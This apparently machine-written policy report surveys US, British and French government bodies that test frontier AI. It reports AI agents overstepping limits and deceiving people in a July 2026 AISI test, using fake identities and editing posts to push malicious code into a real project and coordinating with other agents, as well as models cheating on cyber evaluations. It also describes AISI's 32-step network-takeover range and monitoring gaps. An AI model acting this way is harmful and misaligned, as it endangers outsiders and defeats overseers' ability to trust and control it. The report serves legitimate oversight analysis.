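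More than 100 cyber security experts and executives wrote in a letter to the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good", the Associated Press reported. Many said they regularly used other models for the same work. The signatories wanted the government to lift its restrictions on Mythos and had no known access to the classified results, so the letter doesn't show that Warner was wrong. But if the signatories are right, the classified systems are in more danger than his story implies, because attackers could find the same flaws with a model that is easier to get.

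The public evidence shows at most that Mythos quickly found weaknesses in some highly sensitive systems. That alone would justify the testing. But the public learned of it from a remark at a hearing and from an unnamed official, and neither source gave figures. Although the NSA can't publish a list of holes in its networks, it could publish the test conditions and a rough success rate, which would be enough to show whether other organisations should worry.

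The restrictions on Mythos came from a separate decision. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the administration told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and its more limited public version, Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, but said the government's security concern did not justify such steps. According to Straight Arrow, the United States had never before applied export controls directly to an AI model, and the legal basis was disputed. Developers could conclude that a worrying test result might have serious consequences even under a voluntary programme, which would give them a reason not to take part.

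The order also hurt the government's own work. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a partial loss of access, while Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had lost access to Mythos. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access too. Two of the bodies best able to judge how dangerous the model was could therefore no longer examine it fully when governments most wanted to know.

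### CAISI loses staff and stops publishing

CAISI struggled while the NSA's role grew. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 8 November 2026) found that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If an experienced AI researcher costs $500,000 a year, the centre's entire budget would pay for twenty researchers and no computers.

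The centre has also lacked a permanent leader for months. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost the director's job after four days. He had moved across the country and given up shares in Anthropic to take it. White House officials were worried about his ties to the company, according to Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now holds both jobs.

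By August members of Congress were asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. The centre helped issue the incident practices in October, but they contain no test results for particular models.

The article's main claim was that officials at the centre had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. The claim relies on two former government officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It is plausible because CNA had reported in October that officials from the centre would move to the White House.

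Critics fear that the arrangement endangers the centre's independence. Officials close to the president might soften or withhold findings that embarrass the technology industry, or let politics influence decisions on matters such as biological weapons. Suppose CAISI's testers find that a model from a company with close ties to the White House gives useful help with a pathogen. They could report this to NIST, a scientific agency, as a technical result, but if they report to the president's staff, someone may ask them to wait until after the launch. Outsiders would not notice the delay, particularly as the centre no longer publishes its results.

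Others argue that access to the White House could give the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. Test results matter only if someone acts on them, and an office with $10 million and an acting director can't force a large company to act. If a finding reached the president's advisers the same day, they might at least call the company. The centre also has little protection where it is now. In May Tom's Hardware noted that it had no permanent legal standing, whereas Congress has established the NSA's AI Security Center in law.

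Both arguments could be right, since the centre might gain influence inside the government and lose trust outside it. The reporting to the White House probably didn't cause CAISI to stop publishing, because CAISI had stopped by August and the reporting seems to have started later. The departures are a more likely cause, though the administration may also have preferred to keep results secret once the June order had made cyber testing classified. If the centre starts publishing again, and some of the reports are unwelcome to American companies, the critics will have less reason to worry. This is hard to judge while the arrangement is informal, because there is no written rule on who may change a report.

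Whoever runs the tests also faces an older technical problem. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there was no standard process for testing how safely they act in the real world. Testers have usually checked only the final result. If an agent books the right flight but makes a serious mistake along the way, testers won't see it unless they read every step. Reading every step takes much longer than scoring an answer, and CAISI has few people to do it.

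### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, a few days after he and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it, and Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael also has a role. According to MeriTalk (2026), the Force coordinates the administration's AI strategy and has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee the technology. Its recommendations are therefore due around 1 February 2027.

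Putting the intelligence director in charge has some advantages. Clayton can see the NSA's classified test results, and agencies that would ignore the Commerce Department have to respond to him. But he also oversees agencies that NSPM-11 requires to adopt AI quickly, so he has an interest in rules that don't slow them down. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and Michael means treating the safety of AI models as a national security matter that needs secrecy. He thinks this overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

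Trump said the Force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and critical infrastructure operators as well as AI companies, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This partly answers Toh, but outreach is a weak safeguard if these groups can't see the test results they are supposed to comment on.

Clayton said on 17 October that one of his main priorities was how companies report incidents. He said the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", and the Force was considering mandatory reporting. He gave the example of Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. The government told the company to help those affected and to make sure it didn't happen again.

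Mandatory reporting would go further than the October practices, which only ask companies to report such cases. It would also go further than the June order, under which companies can decline to have their models tested. Its effect would depend on the details. A rule that covered only successful break-ins, for instance, would miss the visa applications. Clayton also said that he did not want to hold companies back, so the rule may be narrow.

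Other departments have started to organise themselves around the Force. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will be the department's main point of contact with Clayton's, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It will coordinate AI-related investigations and prosecutions, including cases against foreign states and fraudsters. The June order had already directed the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

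The Force does not appear to have published any recommendations by early December. The nearest thing to an interim result is a timetable for the September accord, which came out of a meeting between AI companies and the government. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies promised to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027. The committee would oversee the teams and assess whether companies are keeping to the accord.

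That is about a day before the Force's own report is due, so Clayton will probably have to make his recommendations without knowing whether the committee works. The companies will also choose and pay the auditors, who may find it hard to give a client bad news. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing would play if companies set up their own evaluation teams and also hired outside evaluators. CAISI could sensibly repeat a sample of the auditors' tests, without telling the companies in advance which ones. This would cost far less than testing every model, but the centre would first need a director and more staff.

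## Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the most complete example of a civilian AI institute. It tests frontier models before and after release, conducts and funds research, and publishes much of it. By the end of 2025, it had studied more than 30 frontier systems.

AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, a government team that became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, according to its chief strategy officer's official biography, the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that governments needed to understand AI better to make effective policy on it. In a progress report by AISI (2024), the institute's chair recalled that the science department employed only one AI researcher in June 2023. A year later the institute had more than 30 technical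 researchers.

AISI has grown since, though its current staff numbers are unclear. According to the Associated Press, the $10 million for CAISI, the American counterpart, is about an eighth of AISI's budget, which would make AISI's budget about $80 million a year. AISI has also put more than £15 million into research grants. When it advertised for a director in 2026, it offered £100,000 to £162,500 a year. Senior researchers at AI companies can earn several times as much, so AISI has to attract people partly through the work.

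### Access without a veto

AISI has access to unreleased models because their developers allow it. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". It deepened a partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft in May 2026. Like CAISI, it can also test models with some safeguards switched off, including the filters against cyber attacks, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

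AISI is not a regulator and has no power to block a model. Its founding paper gives it the job of informing policy and providing technical tools for regulation. If AISI found that a new model could take over a company's network, it could tell the developer, warn ministers and publish the result, but the developer could still release the model. AISI also works with the NCSC, which turns such findings into advice for businesses.

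AISI can also lose voluntary access to a model for reasons unrelated to Britain. In June 2026, American restrictions on Mythos 5 cut it off from the model. AISI's job is to warn ministers about new models, but it could do little about a decision made in Washington. It was testing the model again by 25 July.

AISI belonged to DSIT, the science department, until the prime minister broke up that department in July 2026. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI moves to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates policy. The Government Digital Service, whose AI security team advises departments, goes to the culture department. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* describes the reorganisation of some of DSIT's other bodies as fragmented.

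The Cabinet Office should give AISI's findings a shorter route to the prime minister. But the same department now leads the adoption of AI across the civil service and has been told to deliver it urgently. An AISI report that a popular model is unreliable would be unwelcome to colleagues trying to roll that model out to every civil servant. This conflict is manageable if AISI keeps control over what it publishes, and its record so far is encouraging.

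### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. It began with questions in a chat window and moved on to "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them in 73% of its attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

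Each of these exercises tests one skill, but a real intruder has to combine dozens. AISI therefore built a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model can practise an attack. The range, named "The Last Ones", imitates the network of a small company. The model starts with a foothold inside it, as if someone had tricked an employee into opening a malicious attachment. It then has to work through 32 steps, from finding the machines on the network to taking over all of it. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

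The attack involves several machines in different parts of the network. A model might find a password in an old file and use it to log in to a second machine, but the password might work nowhere else. The model would then have to detect that this approach had failed and try another without human help. The range is therefore a better test than the shorter exercises of whether a model can carry out an attack on its own.

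A model solves the range if it completes all 32 steps. AISI also counts the steps it completes in each attempt, which helps to compare models that never finish. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to solve the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Much of that lead came from the three complete runs, which contributed 96 of roughly 220 steps. The other seven runs must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

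Several attempts are necessary because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same model can behave differently each time. One bad guess in the first hour can leave it pursuing the wrong machine until its budget runs out. If Mythos Preview's true success rate is three in ten, a single attempt would have had a 70% chance of failing, which would have suggested that the model could not take over the network at all.

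Ten attempts still give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. At 95% confidence, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The results published in May in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* are also uncertain for this reason. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved it in 3 of 10.

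The newer version of Mythos solved the range in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the version from weeks earlier, but the difference could be due to luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time. AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", provides better evidence of progress. It includes the kind of computers that control industrial machinery. The earlier version never finished it because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The newer one finished in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had done so before.

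AISI points out that a developer can improve a model a lot without releasing it under a new name. This complicates any scheme that tests models before release, because if the developer keeps training the model after handing it over, the testers may approve a weaker model than the one customers eventually get.

### From the range to real networks

The results show that Mythos Preview can attack a small, badly defended network once it is inside, but not that it could break into a bank. Nobody defends AISI's range during an attack, and the range lacks much of the security software that a careful company would install. AISI also doesn't penalise a model for actions that would set off an alarm.

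The missing alarms probably make the biggest difference. A model that succeeds in 30% of its attempts has about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, as long as a failed attempt doesn't hinder the next ones. On a network with good monitoring, the first failure might alert a security team, which could then lock the account and disconnect the machine before the model tried again.

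The test may understate the danger in other respects. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so an attacker with more money could presumably get further. A criminal could also help the model when it got stuck, whereas AISI leaves it to work alone. AISI writes that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems, and it is building ranges with active defenders to find out. Until then, the 3 in 10 result is more worrying for a company with old software and no monitoring than for one with a good security team.

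AISI also measures how quickly models improve. It estimates how long an expert would need for each of its shorter tasks, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months for the best models. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which means a nearly sixfold increase in a year instead of a nearly threefold one.

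Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, though AISI couldn't measure by how much. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt, so the test couldn't show how much harder a task it could handle. The task times are also uncertain, because AISI has timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. The trend is reliable enough to plan by, but not precise enough to base a decision on the difference between 4.7 months and five.

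### Results from the second half of 2026

In its later work, AISI increasingly studies how models behave during a test, as well as how well they do. In July 2026 it reported that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities. Testers can miss this cheating if they look only at the final score. AISI has since released a free tool, Transect, that helps evaluators follow an agent's work.

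Also in July, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the recent gap holds, restricting access to a dangerous closed model gives defenders perhaps half a year before a similar model is available to everyone. A joint assessment with CAISI found that another model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading closed American ones.

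In September AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, although nobody had told it to. In a supply-chain attack, the intruder tampers with software that the target will later install. AISI needs OpenAI's cooperation because its access to the company's models is voluntary. Publishing an unflattering finding is therefore some evidence that this dependence has not made the institute timid, though outsiders can't see which findings it has withheld.

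AISI studies biological risks as well as hacking. In October it examined whether developers can make biological AI models safer by removing dangerous material from their training data. It found that this worked for the protein models it studied, but someone might be able to undo the protection by training such a model further.

### The incident of July 2026

AISI's interest in unsanctioned attacks came partly from its own experience. On the morning of 28 July 2026, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had been comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents had taken 19 actions in total against real people and organisations on the internet.

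Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI describes most of the cases as parts of one sustained effort, so "one run in five" probably overstates how common the behaviour was.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also left messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and some later agents found and reused its accounts.

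AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they did not break out of its test environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions implied that there was no permitted way to solve the task. But AISI notes that agents also misbehaved in runs with sound instructions, so the faulty instructions explain only part of the misbehaviour.

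AISI responded well to the alert, stopping the tests within about an hour, and found no real-world harm. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, and admits that it did not revisit its rules on internet access quickly enough as models improved. An earlier hint came in April, when AISI reported that an agent in one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff.

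OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported similar problems in their own tests within the previous month, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI has since been tightening its controls on internet access and adding live monitoring that can block an agent. It also planned an outside review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. AISI needs that review more than most organisations would because it advises others on containing agents, and its own account of the incident, however frank, is a self-assessment.

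### From safety to security

In February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation, on the risks of frontier AI. It would also get a team to work on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

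The government's reason was that the institute should concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber attacks, fraud and weapons. AISI had pointed out in 2024 that state evaluators can use national security information that others lack, so it makes sense for an institute with limited staff to prioritise the work that nobody else can do.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the effects of AI on society, criticised the move. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported that the announcement came amid controversy over signs that the government was losing interest in AI safety, and over its refusal, along with the United States, to sign an international agreement on AI. The word "security" suggests that harm comes from enemies and criminals. Harm that involves no attacker, such as a benefits office wrongly refusing thousands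 of claims because of a bad model, could easily fall outside the remit of a body that focuses mainly on attacks.

In October 2025 Adam Beaumont, previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, became the institute's interim director. At GCHQ he had worked on threats from AI and on getting the intelligence community to adopt AI responsibly (UK government, *Interim Director*). He replaced the founding director, Oliver Ilott, whom DSIT had promoted (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, read the appointment as a step towards security and defence "and away from safety".

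The first half of that judgement is hard to dispute, but the second fits the institute's published work less well. Under Beaumont, AISI published or funded

- tests of Anthropic's models for misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend (November 2025)
- a study in the journal *Science* of how chatbots persuade people (December 2025)
- 60 outside projects on alignment, the effort to prevent such unintended aims, through a programme with £27 million in total funding (February 2026)
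- tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research (April 2026)
- a study of how the wording of a question affects a model's tendency to flatter its user (April 2026)
- a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee (May 2026).

Research takes months or years, so some of this work must have started before Beaumont arrived and is weak evidence of his priorities. The work from spring 2026 is better evidence, because he had been in charge for half a year and could have stopped it. The 2023 founding paper put both safety and security within the institute's scope, and safety was never a separate department that someone could close. The incident of July 2026 involved both. It began as a security test, but the problem was an agent that deceived people without any attacker telling it to. In October AISI published a further study of why Mythos 5 had behaved that way.

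The critics have a stronger case on everyday harms. No title on AISI's blog, before or after the change of name, concerns discrimination, for example in hiring or lending, so the new name may have confirmed a gap that already existed. AISI has continued to study some effects on ordinary users, such as whether chatbots misinform voters and whether they say they are AI when asked.

Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026. His successor as director is Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and long-standing government adviser on AI who helped to set up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). The new chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, has been there since the beginning, according to his official biography. He was head of safety in the original taskforce and later led the institute's technical research and evaluation teams. UKTN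 incorrectly presents him as joining at the same time as de Zoete.

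## France's institute under the defence secretariat

France has linked its cyber-security agency and its civilian testers in one network. The National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA in French) opened on 31 January 2025, ten days before an international AI summit in Paris. It brings together four public bodies, according to one of them, the measurement laboratory LNE (2025). All four already existed (Campus France, *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs*, 2025), so the French government, unlike Britain's with AISI, did not have to build an organisation from scratch.

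The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) and the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE) steer the network, according to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA : l’INESIA précise ses missions* (2026). The SGDSN serves the prime minister and coordinates security policy between ministries. The DGE is the part of the economy ministry that supports business.

The SGDSN has access to secrets that a civilian institute would struggle to get. Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* explains that the SGDSN prepares the president's defence councils, which are closed meetings on matters such as nuclear deterrence and intelligence. But much of its work is coordination. Its head, Nicolas Roche, told deputies that its task was to coordinate the 2025 review of national strategy, not to write the whole text, according to the Assemblée nationale's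 record. It seems to play a similar role in INESIA.

A government document, *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025), presents the institute as a way to create trust in AI and calls it a first in Europe. The second claim can only be true of the European Union, because Britain had opened its own institute more than a year earlier.

### What each member brings

| Member | What it is | What it brings |
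|---|---|---|
| ANSSI | National cyber-security agency, under the SGDSN | Knowledge of attacks, and experience with certifying security products |
| Inria | National research institute for computing | Researchers, and a new programme on evaluating AI |
| LNE | National measurement laboratory | Test methods, and more than 1,500 past evaluations of AI systems |
| PEReN | Government experts on digital regulation | Technical help for regulators |

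ANSSI describes itself as the national authority on AI-related cyber-security. Unlike Britain's NCSC, it is not part of an intelligence service, so a company that reports a flaw in its model to ANSSI has less reason to fear that the agency will exploit the flaw.

The agency's main advice on AI is *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk approach*, a risk analysis from February 2025. It covers the cyber risks to AI systems and recommends how to account for security when developing and integrating them. According to ANSSI, 19 foreign partners and five French bodies co-signed it, including the other three members of INESIA. This many signatures give the advice some weight abroad, but a text that 25 organisations can accept is unlikely to be very specific.

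A bill before the French parliament would extend ANSSI's role beyond advice. It would impose cyber-security duties on about 15,000 organisations and have ANSSI check on them. The most critical of these would risk fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, Clubic reports. Deputies added software publishers to the bill, so it might cover companies that develop AI tools. The National Assembly adopted the bill on 17 November 2026, but it still had to agree on a final text with the Senate. If the bill passes, a company might be less frank with ANSSI in a voluntary test, because the same agency could later inspect it.

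LNE has measured the performance of AI for more than 15 years, in language processing, image processing and robotics. A measurement laboratory is good at controlling the conditions of a test so that others can reproduce the result. To compare two weeding robots, for example, it would control the light and the height of the weeds, then count the damaged crops. Much of this experience must predate today's frontier models, which are harder to test because they can do so many things.

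Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on the safety and reliability of AI systems, as LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) reported in October. The money is for Inria's research, not INESIA's budget. Even if Inria spent it all in one year, it would be roughly a fifth of what AISI seems to spend annually.

It is unclear how many people work for INESIA or what it costs, because the members' staff also do other jobs.

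### The programme for 2026 and 2027

INESIA presented its first roadmap, with eleven projects, about a year after its launch. LeMagIT's account of them is the most detailed, and it suggests that some would not usually be called projects. One is a quarterly meeting at which the DGE tells the members about changes in how France applies the AI Act, the EU's law on AI.

Several of INESIA's projects are meant to help regulators. France has chosen at least 16 regulators to enforce the AI Act, and INESIA is to give them tools for evaluating AI. This is probably a good use of a small network. A bank regulator knows lending law well but may never have tested a model, and it would be wasteful for each regulator to hire its own testing team.

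ANSSI and PEReN are also building an open-source library for evaluating detectors, programs that try to tell whether text, images, sound or video came from AI. Viginum, the state service that looks for foreign interference online, is helping. A detector can do well in its maker's own tests and fail elsewhere. It might, for instance, rely on tiny patterns that an image generator leaves behind, which can disappear when a social network compresses the picture. The members plan to test detectors on public content, which should reveal such failures.

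The most developed method is SEPIA, a project that ANSSI has led since 2025 to evaluate the security of AI systems and of security products that use AI. Suppose a company sells an email filter that uses a model to catch malicious attachments. SEPIA would cover it roughly as follows:

1. The members list known attacks on such systems. One is to pad a malicious file with pages of harmless text until the model rates the whole file as harmless.
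2. They list countermeasures. The filter could rate each part of a file separately.
3. They write evaluations and penetration tests, in which a tester attacks the product as an intruder would.
4. Outside auditors, whom ANSSI would probably certify, run the tests and see how many padded files get through.

The members had already started on the list of attacks when the roadmap came out. If the remaining steps work, a hospital buying the filter could rely on an auditor's report instead of the brochure. However, the report would apply to only one version of the filter, and the list can't include attacks that haven't been invented yet.

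INESIA's work on frontier models is at an earlier stage. The institute wants to provide a counterweight to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic analysing the risks of their own models. LeMagIT writes that for the most serious risks, such as hacking and nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, outsiders generally have to rely on what the developers report. AISI and CAISI are exceptions, but neither works for the French government.

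For now the members plan to find the most relevant research, assess ways of reducing the risks and assemble test data, first for models and then for AI agents. This work is mostly preparation for testing models. It is unclear whether INESIA has evaluated any named frontier model, let alone an unreleased one.

LeMagIT also found no public dates for the most important results. In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, National Law Review reported. This gives the French regulators more time before they need the tools, but the work on frontier models remains as urgent as before, because companies are developing those models regardless of the EU's schedule.

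### Repairing a model after an attack

Around the summit of February 2025, ANSSI ran a crisis exercise on attacks against AI systems at the Campus Cyber, a site that companies and public agencies share. In its review, ANSSI (2025) writes that it wanted AI and cyber security specialists to work together more closely, and that 11 questions guided the participants, who came from the public and private sectors. ANSSI also counts 57 press articles as a success, though press coverage does not show how well anyone would cope in a real crisis.

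According to an annex by ANSSI, the participants concluded that patches, the usual repair for software, often don't work for AI models because models are complex and depend on each other, and because an update can disrupt changes customers have made.

Suppose a tax office has further trained a commercial model on 10,000 of the office's letters so that it drafts replies in the right style. A researcher discovers that a certain phrase makes the model reveal parts of those letters. The developer fixes the original model, but the tax office is using an altered copy. To get the fix, the office has to train the fixed version on its letters and repeat its tests, which might take weeks.

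In the meantime, the office needs something quicker. The participants discussed putting separate safeguards around a model, either instead of patches or in addition to them. The office could install a filter the same day to block the phrase, which would help until an attacker thought of a different wording.

The participants also discussed adding AI flaws to the existing system of coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the supplier first and the public later. That seems right, but as the tax office case shows, the supplier may not know who has altered its model and so can't warn everyone who needs to know before the flaw becomes public.

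### The defence ministry's own agency

In 2024, the armed forces ministry set up a separate body for its own AI, the Ministerial Agency for Defence AI (AMIAD). It builds systems and gets them into service. Theatrum Belli's *Repenser la cybersécurité à l’ère de l’IA de défense* describes two of its projects. One is a June 2025 agreement with the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation on research into AI for air combat. The other is Pendragon, which is supposed to give the army, by 2027, a force of robots coordinated by a shared AI.

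AMIAD is under pressure to work quickly. The armed forces ministry wants to be ready for a possible major war by 2030, and in June 2026 its minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an "essential security interest", according to the ministère des Armées' *L’IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026). EU law lets member states set aside some ordinary purchasing rules to protect such interests, so the decision may make it easier to buy from French suppliers.

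Building military AI and evaluating AI are formally separate. AMIAD is not a member of INESIA, and none of the projects that LeMagIT describes gives INESIA a say over whether the army may use a system. This protects INESIA from military pressure to produce favourable results quickly. It also means that INESIA does not act as a check on Pendragon, and it is unclear whether anyone outside the ministry does.

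The two sides do work together on security. AMIAD co-signed ANSSI's risk analysis and takes part in SEPIA. If a SEPIA tester found that a sticker on a wall could make a camera system overlook a person, AMIAD's engineers would learn of it and could check their robots for the same weakness. They could also tell the civilian members about attacks that an army has to expect, such as jamming the link between two robots. But SEPIA deals only with attacks, so AMIAD would have to find out for itself whether its robots overlook people in fog.

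Commercial adoption has a place inside INESIA because the DGE, which helps to steer the institute, also has the job of helping French technology companies grow. Suppose INESIA tested several models and found that the one from Mistral, the best-known French developer, was the easiest to trick. The SGDSN would presumably want every ministry to know at once, while the DGE might ask for a second round of tests. A second round could catch a mistake, but an outsider could not tell whether that was the reason for the request.

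The prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, has recently favoured caution. After a classified meeting at the SGDSN on 19 November 2026, he said that the state had for years been tempted to spend on new digital uses before protection. He now wanted to put protection first, even if new applications arrived late, according to Boursorama's *La menace cyber à un niveau "grave et inédit"* (2026). By contrast, President Trump told American agencies in his June memorandum to get frontier models to their staff without delay. Lecornu was talking about cyber security in general, though, and his government is also spending €200 million on researching and using AI for cyber defence.

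### A network in place of an institute

The French institute was cheap and quick to set up, because nobody had to find a building or compete with AI companies for a hundred new researchers. It also gives people who can read classified reports a reason to talk to people who know how to design a fair test. An ANSSI analyst who knows from a secret source that a foreign service is poisoning training data could suggest that LNE test for this, without revealing the source.

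The drawback is that INESIA depends on staff who have other duties, and those duties are growing. France suffered a series of cyber attacks in 2026. One of them, which the government attributes to Iran, hit hundreds of connected refrigerators. If an ANSSI engineer is writing penetration tests for SEPIA when attackers get into a large public body, the tests will have to wait. La Lettre's *Cyber : le compte-gouttes des créations de postes* (2026) reported on 3 December that the government was struggling to strengthen the state's cyber services despite its plans. The budget programme that funds the SGDSN's work also needed extra money during 2025, according to the Sénat, although it got an increase for 2026.

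France's public auditors, the Cour des comptes (2025), examined the country's AI policy as a whole and found that its governance was still complex, despite several successful examples of coordination. The state had planned to spend €1.1 billion from 2023 to 2025, a third less than it first announced, but had used only 35% of that by the end of June 2025 because most schemes started slowly. In the full report, available on the official website Vie publique, the auditors describe the strategy's first phase as having made less clear progress in defence and security than in other areas. These findings are indirect evidence about INESIA, but a network of four members and two steering offices looks vulnerable to the same problems.

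INESIA has also had a low public profile. In July 2026, eighteen months after the launch, Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) still called it the "future" institute. That may be a slip, but few journalists would make the same one about AISI. The article covers a Franco-German agreement to cooperate on evaluating the most advanced models, and says the two governments gave no details of projects or funding.

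Access to models may be a bigger obstacle than staff. Inria's head, Bruno Sportisse, argued in November that France needs its own test benches, because developers will only find it worthwhile to talk to evaluators who have something to offer. Alliancy's *L'Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l'urgence* goes too far in adding that evaluation will remain utopian if developers refuse to share information such as a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A simulated network like AISI's only requires a way to run the model. But Sportisse has a point about having something to offer, since INESIA plans to use open-source tools for part of its testing, and developers can run those themselves.

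President Macron tried to improve access on 9 November 2026 with an international declaration. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA objected that it is too weak. INESIA could still cite it when asking OpenAI for a test account, which would cost nothing and soon show how far the company will act on its promise.

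Before INESIA existed, the think tank Institut Montaigne proposed a more ambitious design. Its *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* called for an evaluation centre that would pool existing bodies in 2024 and later lead to a full French AI authority. INESIA resembles the first step. An authority with its own staff would be easier to hold responsible, and a law could protect its right to publish. But France was supposed to pass its cyber-security bill by October 2024 and still hadn't finished passing it in November 2026, so an institute that had to wait for a law might not exist yet.

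A small permanent team of perhaps twenty people would be a reasonable next step. ANSSI would be unable to call them away, and a written rule would let them publish their results without asking either steering office. INESIA's promised rankings of models and agents would then be a good test of its independence, especially if a French model came last.

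## When testing is worth the delay

An agency that tests an AI system before using it has to manage without the system during the tests. The delay is worthwhile if the harm the tests prevent outweighs the good the system would have done in that time. People who argue for speed or for assurance rarely estimate both, but even a rough calculation helps to show what they disagree about.

### The case for speed

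Officials who want to move faster usually start by pointing to rivals. Ewbank, who ran the CIA's digital directorate until early 2024, warns in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that American agencies must master AI or "risk obsolescence and irrelevance". She argues that sensors now collect more data than people can process, and that adversaries often ignore the legal and ethical limits that American agencies follow. At a conference held by SCSP, a Washington policy group, David Elsen, an intelligence officer at the US Indo-Pacific Command, said that failing to adopt AI carries more risk than adopting it, according to the group's own summary, *AI+Intelligence Summit*.

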